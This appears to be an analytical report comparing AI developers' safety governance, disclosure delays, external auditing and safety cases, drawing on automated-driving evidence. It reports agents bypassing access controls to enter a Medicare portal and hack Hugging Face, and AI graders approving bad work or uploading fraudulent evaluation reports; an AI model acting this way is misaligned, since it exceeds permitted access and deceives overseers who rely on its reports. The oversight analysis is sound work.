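The evidence from automated driving suggests five things to compare AI developers on. Each can leave a record of what a company did on a particular date, which is harder to embellish than a policy.

| Indicator | Evidence from driving | Question for an AI developer |
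|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | Waymo's Safety Board can hold back software; ATG had no full-time safety manager | Can anyone overrule the executives who want to launch? |
| Days from first event to action | 4 for Waymo's flood recall, 316 for Zoox's braking recall | When did the event happen, when did staff find it, and when did they act? |
| Whether the remedy held | Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after a recall | Has the same kind of failure come back? |
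| What outsiders may inspect and publish | Edge Case chose which of Aurora's claims to check | Who picks the evidence, and who can cut the report? |
| Whether the company discloses bad news unprompted | Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging when their video failed | Did the people affected hear about it from the company, and how soon? |

The first indicator needs to cover more than public launches, because AI models, like ATG's test cars, can do harm before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checking a finished model could not have caught the recent incidents, because they arose earlier in development. The indicator should therefore also cover who can stop a training run or withdraw a model from internal use.

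### OpenAI

OpenAI has given outsiders many dates they can use in a comparison. In July 2026 its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then set up a public page for cases of misbehaviour. In September it published the first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

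*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 16 October the page listed 19 cases, mostly from May and June. OpenAI had added four that week, all from June, and had learned of three of them only in August or September.

In one of these cases, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning repeatedly included doubts about whether this was ethical. Another AI model graded the agent's work and marked some of the responses correct. Training on such grades can teach a model to repeat the behaviour, which makes the late discovery more serious.

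The best-documented delay followed an incident in Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching healthcare costs entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the entry in mid-August, while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face hack, and emailed a public government inbox on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) puts the total delay at 84 days. About 58 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed, and about 26 more before it told the government.

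The first delay shows weak monitoring. The second is more revealing about culture, because it shows how OpenAI handled bad news once it had it. OpenAI said it had wanted to give a detailed account after completing its investigation, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waymo filed a recall while it was still developing the repair, though the law required it to file. SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the breach, because it hurt nobody.

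Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI's notice took far too long (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). But the government was also slow. Staff read the email on 11 September but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes further delays in Canberra. The two sides' accounts also differ. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that Albanese said the agent wrote files to an internal server, which OpenAI's account does not confirm. Both sides say there is no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

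OpenAI's remedies included blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improving its grading, and monitoring all such activity. It is too early to know whether they worked. On 6 October an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation, but OpenAI has not made clear whether this came before or after the changes. It published the case within ten days, much faster than it published the June cases.

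OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine human control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly describe the limits of its access. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

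This is less than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

OpenAI's board has a safety committee with the power to delay a release. Outsiders would learn more from a release the committee had delayed against the executives' wishes than from the fact that it has this power.

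### Anthropic

Anthropic went further on access, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the team has six members, with company laptops and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports. It can require the team to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of model design, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

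In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. An outsider who can publish a disagreement about a threshold is a stronger check than one who only confirms that staff follow procedures, as Waymo's auditor did.

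On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees. The objection about revocable authority is the most serious, because Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, and a bank cannot remove its examiners.

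*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a four-level scale for judging such arrangements. It placed the best practice in January 2026 at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level requires deeper access and a look at the whole company, and METR's new role seems to move in that direction. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing.

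There is less evidence on who could stop a release. Anthropic has dropped its written promise to pause unilaterally. In a September pledge that Gyges quotes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave embedded evaluators the jobs of checking that a company keeps its commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess alignment. These evaluators could expose a risky launch but couldn't stop it.

Anthropic is harder to judge on speed and remedies. Сизов links to a TechCrunch report of 9 October that Anthropic could not reliably control its agents and was disconnecting its internal evaluations from the live internet. But Anthropic does not seem to have published a list of dated cases like OpenAI's. Ranking the two by known delays would penalise OpenAI for publishing more.

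### Google, Meta and xAI

The public evidence on the other three is much thinner:

| Indicator | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | Unclear to the AI Safety Index's experts | Little evidence | Musk; the index's experts found no meaningful safety team |
| Days to action | No comparable dated cases | No comparable dated cases | About a day or less in two cases in 2025 |
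| Whether the remedy held | Little evidence | Little evidence | Doubtful |
| Access for outsiders | None of METR's listed partnerships | None of METR's listed partnerships | Has given METR access, but none of its listed partnerships |
| Unprompted bad news | Little evidence | Enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it | Explained failures that the public had already seen |

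Between March 2023 and September 2026, METR lists twelve model assessments done in partnership with developers, all of them on OpenAI or Anthropic models. Google and Meta may share more than this suggests. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies provided their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, then approved which confidential details METR could publish.

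xAI's cases involved its chatbot, Grok. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions and promised that staff would no longer be able to make such changes without review. In July, another update led Grok to post antisemitic messages over about 16 hours. The causes differed, so the first remedy may have worked as intended, but a harmful change had again reached the public.

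### Safety cases for AI models

A safety case could help with the first and fourth indicators because it gives whoever approves a release, and any outside reviewer, a specific argument to reject. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a safety case from a frontier safety framework, which applies to a whole company. A safety case covers one system in one setting and must also explain why meeting the framework's thresholds would make that system safe enough.

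The example is a model that anyone can use through a free account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. Experts identify the abilities it would need, and tests provide evidence that it does not have them. The case expires once later improvements exceed a stated margin, and the developer must then write a new one.

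This kind of argument gets harder to make as models improve. Once a model has the dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will work or that the model will not use those abilities. Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) criticises AI researchers for using the term "safety case" without adopting much of the practice behind it. It mainly objects that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe by controlling hazards throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence, whereas AI safety cases tend to argue that a model is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong.

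Feakins and colleagues also find that one case cites evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument for how the evidence supports the claim. They want developers to keep a hazard log, which records each danger and who is responsible for reducing it, from the start of development until they retire the model. Without such work, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety" that merely endorses a decision already made, as the Nimrod aircraft's did.

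OpenAI's incidents support the main criticism. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its training and evaluation activity, which a safety case for public release might not cover. The criticism is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who note that some industries start a safety case before development and keep updating it.

The proposed solution has problems too. Feakins and colleagues recognise that multiplying probability by severity doesn't work if the possible harm is human extinction, because the severity is effectively infinite. They suggest using the British rule of reducing risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm were infinite, no effort would be disproportionate, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

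### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

A road crash happens at a known time and place and usually leaves visible damage. Some AI harms are harder to see because they are spread across many people. For example, a chatbot's flattery could make millions of users slightly worse at judging their own ideas without any of them noticing. Other harms are discovered late, as the Medicare breach was. The harms that worry frontier developers most would be enormous but may never happen.

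A good record is almost worthless as evidence of safety when the harms are this rare. Under the rule applied to Waymo's fatal crashes, a developer would need about 30 million years without a catastrophe to support Buhl and colleagues' one-in-ten-million target from experience alone.

Evidence about process therefore matters more for AI than for cars. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 1 per cent chance. If an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either, five years without a catastrophe should raise the probability that it is careful only from 50 to 51 per cent. Now suppose 80 per cent of careful developers promptly tell the people affected by an incident, but only 20 per cent of careless ones do. Seeing the company do so once should raise the probability from 50 to 80 per cent.

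At Uber's ATG, for instance, the number of operators caught using their phones gave more warning than the crash record did.

But the 80 and 20 per cent are invented, and nobody has measured the real figures for AI developers. In driving, crash data can eventually show whether a company with an impressive process is safer. There is no such check for AI catastrophes, and companies can learn to satisfy an indicator without becoming safer. Kroll and colleagues already describe much auditing and documentation of AI models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals".

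Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they offer a partial basis for comparing developers. Researchers could test whether developers that disclose incidents quickly and let outsiders publish freely later have fewer repeated failures. They would need every developer to report near misses by the same definition, along with how many tasks its agents had carried out and how much of that activity it had monitored.
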